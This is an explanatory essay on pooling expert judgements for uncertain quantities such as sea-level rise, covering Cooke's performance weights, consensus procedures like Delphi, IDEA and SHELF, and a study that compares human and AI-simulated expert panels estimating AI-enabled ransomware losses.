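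This example is more sensitive than most because C's range nearly fills the span and the weights use only one question. Cooke notes that calibration usually dominates the weights, and that a large widening makes all the experts look informative and reduces the differences between them. The scale also matters, since widening the span on a logarithmic scale gives outer bounds of about 0.25 and 2.69 metres. A town mainly concerned with its upper bound should ask the analyst to repeat the calculation with several widenings, because an expert who says the sea might rise a lot gets a lower item weight for it.

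### Testing the weights on new questions

Performance weights scored better than equal weights on the test questions in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. That comparison favours performance weights, because the same questions were used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to earlier comparisons and also objects that they measured success by the same product of calibration and information that determines the weights.

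Cross-validation avoids scoring the pool on the same questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the resulting pool on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 for a study with ten questions. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. When they averaged over splits of every size, performance weights did better in 23 of the 33 studies, and in 54 of 73 after they added 40 older studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, later applied the 80% split to a larger set of 49 newer studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

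The performance-weighted pool typically scored 3.4 times as high as the equal-weight pool on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on held-back questions. The remaining advantage came from narrower distributions. Across the 49 studies, performance weights had a lower average calibration score on held-back questions than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54). Someone who wants a narrow range may accept the poorer calibration, but the town needs an upper bound that the sea will rarely exceed, and these results do not favour performance weights for that purpose.

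The objection about the measure of success therefore still applies, but a different measure gives some support to performance weights. In a cross-validation by Eggstaff and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke describe, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions. This is good evidence about central estimates but little evidence about the tails.

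Other researchers tested performance weights by removing one test question at a time and found weaker results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but this result was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke replies that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because removing a question takes weight away from the experts who answered it well. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have equal weights and the pool gives 50% to each side. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pool gives only a 32% chance to the tail that was removed. Repeating this for each of the ten tosses makes the results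 look about 100 times less likely under the pool than they do with no toss removed. The bias is real, and holding back two questions in ten should also produce some of it, so Colson and Cooke's results may understate the advantage of performance weights on similar questions.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which removed any lasting differences between people. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance would produce two or three such studies, so differences in test performance are evidently more than luck.

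Any particular set of weights can still depend heavily on which test questions are used. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of those eight had weights ranging from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not a specific weighting.

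### Related questions and small changes

The calibration score treats the test questions as independent. But if several questions concern ice loss in different regions during one unusually warm year, the same surprise can make an expert miss all of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that this gives well-calibrated experts low scores too often. In simulations with strongly related questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have.

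The simplest correction replaces *N* in the formula with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. If A's ten questions are equivalent to 6.7 independent ones, A's score rises from 0.014 to 0.07, which is above the usual 5% threshold. In three real studies with 18 to 21 related questions each, Calleo estimates that the questions were equivalent to about 11 to 13 independent ones. These estimates depend on assumptions about how the questions are related, but they suggest that some experts' poor scores partly reflect the choice of questions.

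Calleo also recalculated the scores from 45 published studies with 453 experts. About 75% of the experts originally scored below 0.05, but this fell to about 53% when the questions were assumed to carry half as much information as their number suggests. Under that assumption, more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 44% of the studies, though a different expert received the most weight in only 9%.

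In Calleo's simulations, correcting the scores did not improve the forecasts, but removing the cut-off did. Performance weights reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights when there was no cut-off, and by little or nothing when the cut-off was optimised. The simulated panels may not resemble real ones, but an analyst should still have a good reason before letting a cut-off remove most of the panel. Calleo also warns that when questions are related, random cross-validation splits can reward experts who happened to be right about one surprise that affected several questions. This would exaggerate the benefit of performance weights, whereas the bias Cooke describes would hide it.

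De Nooy removed one expert or one test question at a time from 49 studies and measured how much the pool's calibration score changed. Larger panels gave more stable scores, while the number of questions had a less consistent effect. Equal weighting had the least stable scores on average, but its bounds may still be stable. Removing a test question cannot change an equal-weight pool's bounds on the sea level, because the weights do not depend on the test.

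Testing experts is probably most useful when some of them are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of AI language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile when the group included unreliable ones.

### Is deep uncertainty an excuse?

Cooke sees the classical model as an alternative to calling uncertainty "deep", a term he thinks has become an "apology for not quantifying uncertainties". People who say that nobody knows the probability distribution treat probability as a fact about the world that science has yet to discover. Cooke treats it as a person's degree of belief, which experts can work out by considering which bets they would prefer. He expects experts to disagree when the science is unfinished, but each can still state a distribution.

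Cooke points out that Frank Knight, whose 1921 book economists often cite for the idea that some uncertainties have no probabilities, was willing to call such uncertainty "subjective" probability. Knight also suggested judging a businessman's opinion by his record in all sorts of situations, which is close to the idea of test questions. Cooke thinks some other uncertainty is merely "shallow", meaning it comes from badly defined terms. Before asking how uncertain society's rate of pure time preference is, for example, modellers should explain how anyone could measure it.

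Leaving out numbers also makes it hard to reason from one step to the next. If six statements in a report each have 80% confidence attached, the chance that all six are true could be anything from 0 to 80%. Cooke also objects to bounds without probabilities, including the pooled intervals for tipping points. He argues that if nobody can tell a good interval from a poor one, any other way of combining them is equally justified. Kriegler and colleagues partly met this objection by varying the weights, but that made their bounds much wider.

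Cooke's alternative is "rational consensus", in which the experts agree on a scientific method for combining their judgements before they see the result. They don't have to adopt the result as their own belief, but they must have a scientific reason to reject it.

The choice of weights can greatly change the combined estimate. In a 2012 study, 12 experts estimated how much the Greenland ice sheet would raise sea level by 2100, and their 95th percentiles ranged from 15 to 120 cm. The 95th percentile of the combined estimate was about 80 cm with equal weights, 60 cm with weights based on the experts' own ratings, and 30 cm with weights based on tested performance. A town building a dike to the 95th percentile would therefore plan for about half a metre more sea-level rise from Greenland alone if it used equal weights instead of performance weights.

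The town's trust in the 30 cm figure should depend on whether experts' performance on the test questions is highly correlated with their performance on the real ones, an assumption identified in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025). Some evidence supports this assumption within a field. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, experienced teachers at a technical training institution scored better than their students on technical questions, so the scores reflect knowledge of the subject.

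The assumption that experts who do well on test questions will also judge the real question well is much weaker for an unprecedented future. The answers to test questions have to become known within months or a few years, while the highest estimates for 2100 depend on ice sheets collapsing in ways that nobody has yet observed. An expert who assumes that the ice will keep behaving as it has recently could do well on the test and also give the narrowest range for 2100. The model would then give the most weight to the expert whose range least allows for a sudden change. Cross-validation can't detect this problem, because the questions held back are of the same kind as the others.

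Cooke can fairly answer that equal weighting also makes an assumption, that the experts are equally good, which the shuffling test contradicts. But that test used the same kind of questions, so it doesn't show who is better at predicting a collapse.

Cooke is right that experts can put probabilities on their beliefs about sea level in 2100, and the town should ask them to. Those probabilities do not remove deep uncertainty as RAND defines it, because people can still disagree about which distribution to use. Until there is evidence that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to forecasts for 2100, an analyst should test the dike against both the 30 cm and the 80 cm figures for Greenland.

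## Reaching agreed bounds through discussion

By talking to each other, the experts can often work out whether A has missed some evidence or C has misread the question, which the town cannot learn from a formula. Behavioural aggregation, in which a group discusses its judgements until it settles on a shared one, can therefore remove mistakes that averaging would keep. But people also agree for bad reasons, such as deference to a senior colleague or tiredness at the end of a long meeting.

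### What a group has agreed to

Reports on expert panels use "consensus" to mean at least three things. The strictest meaning is shared belief, where each expert comes to think privately that, say, 0.4 to 1.8 metres is the right 90% range. This is probably rare on contested questions, and outsiders cannot verify it.

Experts may instead accept a summary as fair while keeping their own views. *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution* describes this kind of consensus in preparations for a trial in infants with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The researchers wanted a combined distribution that fairly represented everybody's beliefs. They produced it with an equal-weight linear pool, so the experts did not have to agree.

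In other cases, consensus means only that the group has met a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of rounds, answers that have stopped changing, or a vote. *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* (Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, 2015) describes a meeting of 15 specialists in a rare childhood disease. The final consensus was a position that the majority accepted as reflecting their opinion, so some of the 15 may have disagreed with it.

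A council told that 1.6 metres is the "consensus" upper bound will probably assume that all three experts believe it, when two may have outvoted the third. Votes are also weak evidence about sea level. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* warns that the share of experts who give an estimate may not match the probability that it is correct.

### The rational impartial observer

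In groups that use SHELF, including several at EFSA, the facilitator asks the experts to imagine a rational impartial observer who has seen the evidence and their private answers and has listened to the whole discussion. The experts then try to agree on what that observer would believe. Anastassiadou, Choi and colleagues (2021) stress in *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides* that the result should not be an average of the experts' answers or a compromise between them.

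This lets experts agree on bounds without changing their own views. A can still think the sea will rise by at most 0.9 metres, while accepting that an observer who can't tell whether A or C is right about the ice sheets would allow for 2 metres. An observer who found all three experts equally credible would hold roughly the equal-weight linear pool of their beliefs. If C had the better arguments, the observer would give C's beliefs more weight, which an equal-weight formula cannot do.

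The drawback is that nobody can ask the imagined observer what they believe. Experts who think C's evidence is poor will expect any rational person to agree with them, so an argument about sea level can turn into the same argument about what the observer would believe. The observer also hears only what the panel says, so if nobody on the panel takes the collapse of an ice sheet seriously, the observer won't either.

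### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In three of the five protocols that Soares and colleagues compared for health care, experts respond to one another's answers. These three protocols differ in who sets the final bounds.

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War to forecast the effect of technology on warfare. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts can then revise their answers. This continues for two or more rounds, until the panel meets its stopping rule. The experts don't have to meet, and each keeps their own bounds. As the blog Healthcare Economist points out, a Delphi panel therefore ends with a set of individual judgements, and the analyst still needs a formula to pool them.

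IDEA is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives a range, a best guess and a level of confidence. The facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts compare their evidence and clear up any confusion about the wording, but they do not have to agree. Each expert then privately gives a second set of answers, which the analyst rescales to a common confidence level and usually averages.

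The developers of SHELF summarise their main protocol as individual elicitation, then group discussion, then a single set of judgements for the impartial observer. Anastassiadou and colleagues followed it closely. Their experts privately gave bounds, a median and quartiles, then discussed the resulting curves. The group first agreed on the observer's plausible range. The facilitator then chose three points inside that range, mainly where the private curves differed most, and the group judged the probability that the true value lay above or below each one. Software fitted a curve to these answers, and the experts adjusted their judgements until they were satisfied with its median and 95% range.

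| Procedure | Final bounds | Must the experts agree? | Pooling formula at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Each expert's own, from the last round | Only if the stopping rule demands it | Yes |
| IDEA | Each expert's own, from the second private answer | No | Yes |
| SHELF | The group's, for the impartial observer | Yes, on the observer's view | No |

SHELF's questions about points inside the range could help the town. The facilitator could ask the group for the probability that the sea will rise by more than 1.2 metres, the most that one of the available dikes can withstand. The council could use the answer even if the experts never agreed on whether the range should end at 1.9 metres or 2.2.

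### Two food safety assessments

EFSA publishes unusually detailed records of such discussions. In *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7*, Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues (2023) asked whether nine heat treatments make pig protein safe enough to feed to poultry and farmed fish. The test was whether a treatment would reduce the spores of *Clostridium perfringens*, a common cause of food poisoning, by a factor of 100,000 in more than 99% of cases. Seven experts each had about a week to give a private range of probabilities for each treatment, and then met to agree on the observer's range.

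The experts' private answers for one treatment, method 4, differed widely. Expert A gave a probability of 0% to 5% and F gave 10% to 33%, while B and C both gave 99% to 100%. In the meeting, the experts whose answers were furthest from the others' explained their reasoning. A and F had relied on a statistical model, which in the draft they were using gave the treatment only about an 18% chance of success. Other experts pointed out that the model had no data above 105°C and did not extrapolate, although the treatment reaches 130°C. C added that for the spores of *Clostridium botulinum*, which are harder to kill, the treatment was equivalent to more than 27 minutes at 121°C, when three minutes is enough.

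A had already said that counting the evidence on *botulinum* would raise A's answer above 50%. F accepted a proposed range of 50% to 100%, and B and C were willing to widen their ranges downwards. The facilitator suggested a lower limit of 66%, and the group agreed on 66% to 100%.

Combining the experts' ranges by formula would have given a much worse answer. The published account reports private ranges for six of the seven experts, and averaging their endpoints gives 59% to 73%. That range falls between the two camps, and neither camp's reasoning supports it. Taking the envelope would have given 0% to 100%. In discussion, the group learned that A and F had relied on a model outside the temperatures for which it had data, and changed its answer accordingly.

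In a less reassuring example from the same record, A privately gave 1% to 33% for method 5, while B and C gave 95% to 99%. After some discussion, A would accept 66% to 90% but doubted an upper limit of 99%. The facilitator proposed a lower limit of 66%, while B and D wanted 90%. The group settled on 80% to 99%. The lower limit is close to halfway between the two proposals, and the upper limit is the one A had doubted. This looks very much like a compromise, although the experts had heard that consensus was not supposed to be one.

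Anastassiadou and colleagues dealt with a harder quantity, namely how much their estimate of Europeans' exposure to certain pesticides would change if all the gaps in the data were filled. Six exposure specialists reached agreement in an online meeting. The toxicologists could not finish in theirs, so the facilitator consulted them by email in three further Delphi-style rounds. They chose one distribution, but all of them also thought a second one reasonable. The researchers ran the rest of the calculation with both to see how much the choice mattered.

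### Whether discussion narrows the range

Many analysts avoid group consensus because they expect it to produce overconfidence. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a review of studies in health economics, found 14 that combined experts' answers with a formula and only three that sought consensus. Some researchers justified using a formula by saying that consensus is known to give distributions that are too narrow. In one pilot study, a group agreed on two estimates that could not both be true: that 70% of patients would heal by a certain time, and that half would take longer than that.

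The best documented cases suggest the opposite. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017) studied people with long experience of two bays in New Zealand, including scientists, recreational users and campaigners. In interviews, each expert scored the harm that various risks would do to fisheries, shellfish farming, recreation or biodiversity, from 0 for none to 1 for total loss. At a workshop, facilitators then had the experts defend their views to each other. Afterwards, the experts scored the risks again privately. Fourteen people gave scores both before and after the workshop.

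Singh and colleagues reasoned that if the experts were simply conforming, their best estimates should move closer together and their ranges should shrink. The best estimates did move closer together, and their average distance from the group mean fell by 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the subject. But the ranges widened by an average of 0.09 for shellfish farming and 0.16 for biodiversity.

| Subject | Experts | Fall in distance from the mean | Increase in width of range |
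|---|---|---|---|
| Shellfish farming | 3 | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| Fisheries | 2 | 0.060 | 0.121 |
| Recreation | 3 | 0.072 | 0.118 |
| Biodiversity | 5 to 6 | 0.076 | 0.159 |

All of these changes were statistically significant, but they come from very few people. Singh and colleagues also had no control group, and they acknowledge that the experts might have changed their answers simply because they had more time to think. The workshop also changed some of the questions. Several experts first named agriculture as a risk because it washes soil into the sea, then named the sediment itself after the workshop, and Singh and colleagues compared the two scores. Sediment also comes from forestry and dredging, so an expert could reasonably give it a wider range than agriculture.

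Hampson and colleagues saw a similar effect at their meeting to prepare for a trial of two drugs for polyarteritis nodosa, a disease of the blood vessels that affects about one child in a million. Statisticians converted each expert's stated certainty into the number of patients a trial would need to produce the same certainty. Hearing these numbers during the discussion led the experts to express less certainty about how the drugs compare. The group thought about it overnight and settled its answer the next morning.

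Even the reduced certainty was high, equivalent to a trial with 39 patients on each drug, when the real trial planned to have 20 on each. The group was much less sure about the chance that the standard drug would work within six months, with a 90% range of 30% to 91%. That range narrowed to between 51% and 86% after the experts saw results from a trial of the same drugs in 140 patients with a related disease. New data of this kind are a better reason to narrow a range than a day of discussion.

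In the elbow surgery study, *Pain score distribution*, seven surgeons estimated the median pain score, out of 50, a year after a total elbow replacement. The ranges they privately considered plausible were between 6 and 19 points wide. The group then agreed on a distribution with an 80% range of 7.9 to 19.6, which is 11.7 points wide. Four of the surgeons had given whole plausible ranges narrower than that.

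The average of the surgeons' private answers gives a probability of about 8% that the median score is below 10, but the group said 20%. For a median score below 16, the two probabilities are nearly identical, at about 70%. One surgeon had given a median of 10 when the others' medians were between 14 and 16, and may have persuaded them to take low scores more seriously. The facilitator had calculated an equal-weight pool and kept it hidden from the surgeons, to check whether the discussion narrowed their uncertainty without good reason.

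These results suggest that a well-run discussion need not produce narrow ranges. They are weaker evidence about groups without a trained facilitator. In all three cases the organisers had also warned the experts about overconfidence or designed the process to reduce it, so the experts may have widened their ranges partly because they were following instructions.

If discussion brings experts' best estimates closer together but widens their individual ranges, the two effects can cancel out. The dike experts' beliefs had a total variance of 0.218, of which 0.082 was the variance of their means. If a discussion halved the variance of the means and made each expert's range 15% wider, the total would be 0.221, so a linear pool would barely change. The average of the experts' upper bounds would rise from 1.5 to about 1.6 metres, because it reflects the wider ranges but not the smaller disagreement.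 A discussion beforehand therefore partly corrects the main fault of averaging endpoints, which is that it ignores disagreement between experts.

### Whether discussion makes answers more accurate

A wider range is an improvement only if the earlier one was too narrow, and none of these three studies had true values to compare with its answers. Other researchers have used questions with known answers. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed comparisons between Delphi panels and simple averages of people's first answers. Delphi was more accurate in 12 of 16 studies and less accurate in two. It was also more accurate than ordinary face-to-face groups in five of eight studies and less accurate in one.

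Hemming and colleagues found much the same in their reef study, which used IDEA. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups, and the pooled answers were almost always better than those of individuals. Answers also improved after the discussion, but because everyone took part in it, the study can't fully separate the effect of discussion from that of answering a second time.

Seeing other people's estimates without their reasons can do harm. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had 144 students answer factual questions five times each. When students saw others' estimates between attempts, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. The truth also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, which makes that range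 less reliable as bounds.

Discussion seems to help more. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people general knowledge questions at a live event. Participants answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. The average of only four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all participants' first answers.

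The results probably differed because people in conversation can hear why somebody chose a number and judge the reason. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this isn't certain, but it fits what happened with method 4. Most of this evidence concerns single best estimates, so it supports using discussion to improve the centre of a range but gives the town much less assurance about the upper bound.

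### Status, anchoring and fatigue

The main worry about agreed bounds is that they reflect how the meeting went more than the evidence. The most basic protection is to collect each expert's answer privately before they hear from anyone else, as all the groups described here did. A reader can then see who changed their answer and by how much.

Private answers at the start do not stop people giving way to a powerful colleague later. Six of the seven experts in the 2023 EFSA exercise belonged to the working group that was writing the assessment, and one of them, expert B, had run the model and thought this might have biased B's answers. The published account identifies the experts only by letter, which protects them from outside criticism, but they had to explain their ranges aloud, so their colleagues knew who had said what.

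IDEA protects better against the influence of status, because experts make their final estimates in private and can ignore a colleague without saying so. The New Zealand workshop also had experts fill in their final forms alone. Once a SHELF group has agreed on the observer's range, each expert could likewise write down their own final range in private and say whether they accept the group's. The council should know if C still favours 2.2 metres after the group has agreed on 1.6.

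Anchoring is harder to avoid, because someone has to suggest the first number. *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards* (Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier EFSA exercise in which the facilitator opened each discussion by proposing a range calculated from the experts' private answers. This saves time, but it gives everyone the same anchor. The facilitator of the elbow study kept a similar calculation hidden. Anastassiadou and colleagues tried to reduce a different kind of anchoring, the experts' attachment to their own medians and quartiles, by asking the group for probabilities at fixed values instead.

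The 2021 exercise was also demanding. Eight experts each judged 52 combinations of material, treatment and microbe, and then had to agree on a range for each. The 2023 exercise covered only nine treatments, but the summary of the last one records no separate debate. The facilitator proposed the range that the group had just agreed for the previous treatment, and the experts accepted it. This may have been reasonable because the two treatments were similar, but fatigue could also explain it.

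Anastassiadou and colleagues needed results for ten groups of consumers, but had the experts judge each source of uncertainty in detail only for Italian adults, because repeating this for all ten groups would have taken ten times as long and tired the experts out. The experts later considered how the other groups differed. One expert noticed that two important data gaps mattered much less for those groups, and the team ran new calculations before the final discussion.

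A good record of the discussion is the best way to tell whether people were persuaded or pressured. For method 4, the record shows that A and F changed their positions after hearing a specific fact about the model. For the lower limit on method 5, it mostly shows people proposing numbers. An analyst should trust the agreed bounds more for method 4, even though the group reached "consensus" in both cases.

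### When to report two ranges

If experts still hold different models of the system after a good discussion, and the available evidence doesn't show which is right, the group should report a range for each model. For the dike, that might be 0.3 to 1.0 metres if the Antarctic ice retreats slowly and 0.8 to 2.2 metres if it retreats fast. The group should also report how likely it thinks a fast retreat is, if it has a view. A single range of 0.3 to 2.2 metres would hide how much the bounds depend on the speed of retreat, which scientists may be able to determine before the dike needs raising.

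Two ranges also make sense if the experts' final ranges still don't overlap, or if the disagreement is partly about values. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* suggests that reporting the different views may then be more appropriate than combining them.

Reporting two ranges can make the result harder to use. Hampson and colleagues wanted a single agreed starting point because different starting points would have led to different conclusions from the same small trial and left doctors without a clear answer. Convenience is a fair reason to seek agreement, but it does not show that the experts' differences are unimportant. The analyst can check whether they matter by running the decision model with each range. The council can ignore the disagreement if the 1.2-metre dike is good enough under both ranges. If the dike is good enough under only one, the council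 needs to see both ranges before it builds.

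## Human and simulated expert panels in an AI risk model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) combines private ranges, a group discussion and a pooling formula to estimate how much economic harm criminals and spies could do with AI's help. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, led the project, which modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers questioned human experts about one kind and had an AI model play the part of the experts for all nine.

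### From small estimates to a yearly loss

The human experts considered ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. In this scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break in, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand money. The expected loss per year is

number of groups × attacks per group × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives criminals no real help. They assumed 10 groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack. Multiplying these gives expected damage of $102 million a year.

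Some of these factors are calculated from other estimates. The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps that must all succeed, including getting into the network (60%), running malicious code (50%) and gaining administrator rights (70%). The damage is $650,000 for recovery plus an average ransom of $165,000, because the researchers assumed that 30% of victims pay about $550,000 each.

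Errors in the same direction compound when the step probabilities are multiplied. If an analyst sets each of the nine probabilities 10% too high, the overall chance of success comes out at about 2.4 times what it should be. Independent errors would partly cancel, but someone who overestimates criminals' chances at one step may well do the same at the next.

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each of these baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, describes a test of such a review. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave to one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three, but called one that had been raised from 50% to 85% "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. That looks like anchoring, and a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

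### Nine experts, fifty questions

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change the factors, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability. The researchers defined each level by the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve. The tasks came from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. A typical question was how many groups would attempt these attacks if they had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

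The panel followed the IDEA procedure, with an online workshop between the two rounds. For each estimate, panel members answered the four-step question with bounds, a best guess and a level of confidence.

The researchers then fitted a curve to each answer. For probabilities they used a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities they used a PERT distribution, which has a lower limit *a*, an upper limit *b* and a peak at the best guess *m*. Its mean is

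(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

Software adjusts *a* and *b* until the share of the curve between the expert's bounds matches the expert's confidence. For example, an expert might guess 30 groups and be 80% sure that the number lies between 20 and 40. If the other 20% is split equally between the two sides, the fitted curve runs from about 10 to 50.

This avoids extending the expert's range linearly to reach a higher confidence level. But it also treats more than 50 groups as impossible, although the expert never said so. The problem is worse for damage, where a few catastrophic attacks could account for much of the total. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling them separately.

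### Sampling one expert at a time

To calculate the total, a computer picks one of the nine experts with equal probability, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times.

Drawing each factor from a different expert would break up the experts' overall views. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups making 200 attacks each, while another expects 40 groups making 800 each. If the computer keeps each expert's answers together, it gets either 2,000 or 32,000 attacks, with an average of 17,000. If it mixes them freely, half of its draws combine one expert's number of groups with the other's attack rate. Those draws give 8,000 attacks, a total neither expert expects, and the average falls to 12,500. With nine experts and ten factors, free mixing would take every value from the same expert only about once in 390 million draws.

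The result is an equal-weight linear pool of the experts' estimates of total harm, so disagreement between them widens the final range. But the computer draws each expert's factors independently. An expert who is unsure how useful AI will be to criminals is likely to be too low or too high on several factors at once. Independent draws omit this correlation, so the range of total harm from each expert is probably too narrow.

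### What the experts' disagreement can show

Nobody knows the true values of these factors, so Murray and colleagues could not test the experts' accuracy. Instead, they checked whether experts gave wider ranges on the questions where their best guess was further from the group's mean. Each expert's rank correlation between range width and distance from the group's mean was between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

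A high correlation means that an expert was less sure when colleagues disagreed, which is reasonable if everyone has the same information. It is not evidence of accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong, as the researchers point out. An expert who knows something the others don't also has good reason to disagree confidently.

The researchers also suggest that experts with low scores may be systematically over- or underconfident, but the measure can't show this. If an expert made every range ten times narrower, neither the order of the ranges by width nor the rank correlation would change. Scale may also raise the correlation, because an expert who expects very large numbers will often give wide ranges and be far from the mean for that reason alone. The measure is more useful for planning a discussion, since a narrow range far from everyone else's is worth asking about.

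The experts' estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of groups, than for probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while the spread for probabilities stayed about the same. Some of the difference arises because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but the experts at the workshop also disagreed about what limits the number of criminals. Some thought that AI would bring in few new groups because the main barriers are not technical. For instance, LockBit, a ransomware organisation, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that new groups could operate without such an organisation by reusing old ransomware code.

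A few answers may have been mistakes. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of AI capability. An analyst should ask the experts about answers like these before pooling them.

### Five experts played by one AI model

The human study took so much expert time that the researchers ran it for only one scenario, which involved ransomware. For the other eight, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, instructed to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. They also gave this simulated panel the ransomware questions to compare it with the human panel.

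The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies quantities, so these differences compound. If the number of groups and the number of attacks per group are both half the human figure, the total number of attacks is a quarter of it. For the ransomware scenario, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's. If the same pattern holds for the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

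The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system than for a less capable one. This is inconsistent with the question, in which the more capable system can do everything the less capable one can. One human expert reviewed the simulated estimates for implausible values. This kind of review may catch an odd value but is unlikely to catch a general tendency towards low estimates.

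The simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human ones did. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether this was genuine agreement or a lack of diversity. Later experiments in *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) suggest that much of the agreement comes from a lack of diversity. First answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between specialists played by the same AI model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same specialist. After the panel saw a summary of its first answers, the gap between specialists shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models fell only to 4.4.

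In another test, the researchers replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", and the average estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points. Two human panels answering the same questions had differed by 16.6 points. Agreement among five simulated experts is therefore closer to one opinion repeated five times than to five separate opinions, and an analyst who treats their spread as a plausible range will set bounds that are much too narrow. Lorenz and Fritz recommend the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between AI models as better signs of uncertainty.

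### Testing simulated panels

Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole Delphi process, with five simulated experts and an AI mediator that summarised their answers between rounds. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI study, so their study is not a fully independent check.

The researchers first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had a panel estimate it from the other systems' scores and descriptions. Across three benchmarks, the two models' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. Taking the average of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels did much worse when the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the estimates evidently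 drew on knowledge of those systems and benchmarks.

The ranges were less reliable, containing the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The task was also far easier than judging how many criminals will use AI, because most of the hidden scores fell between scores that the panel could see. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden system had outperformed all the others.

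Lorenz and Fritz then gave the ransomware questions to their own simulated panels. As in the SaferAI study, the simulated panels' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but their quantity estimates were not. The table shows each panel's median answers after the second round for the most capable AI system considered.

| Panel | Groups | Attacks per group per year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
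| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The product of the two medians is only a rough guide to the total number of attacks, but it differs widely between panels. The Claude Opus 4.1 panel implies about 13 times as many attacks as the human panel, and the GPT-5.1 panel implies about a third fewer. Simulated panels therefore don't always give low estimates, and the choice of AI model can matter more than anything the simulated experts discuss. Both panels listed much the same limits on the number of criminals, such as law enforcement, so their written reasons don't explain why their numbers were so far apart.

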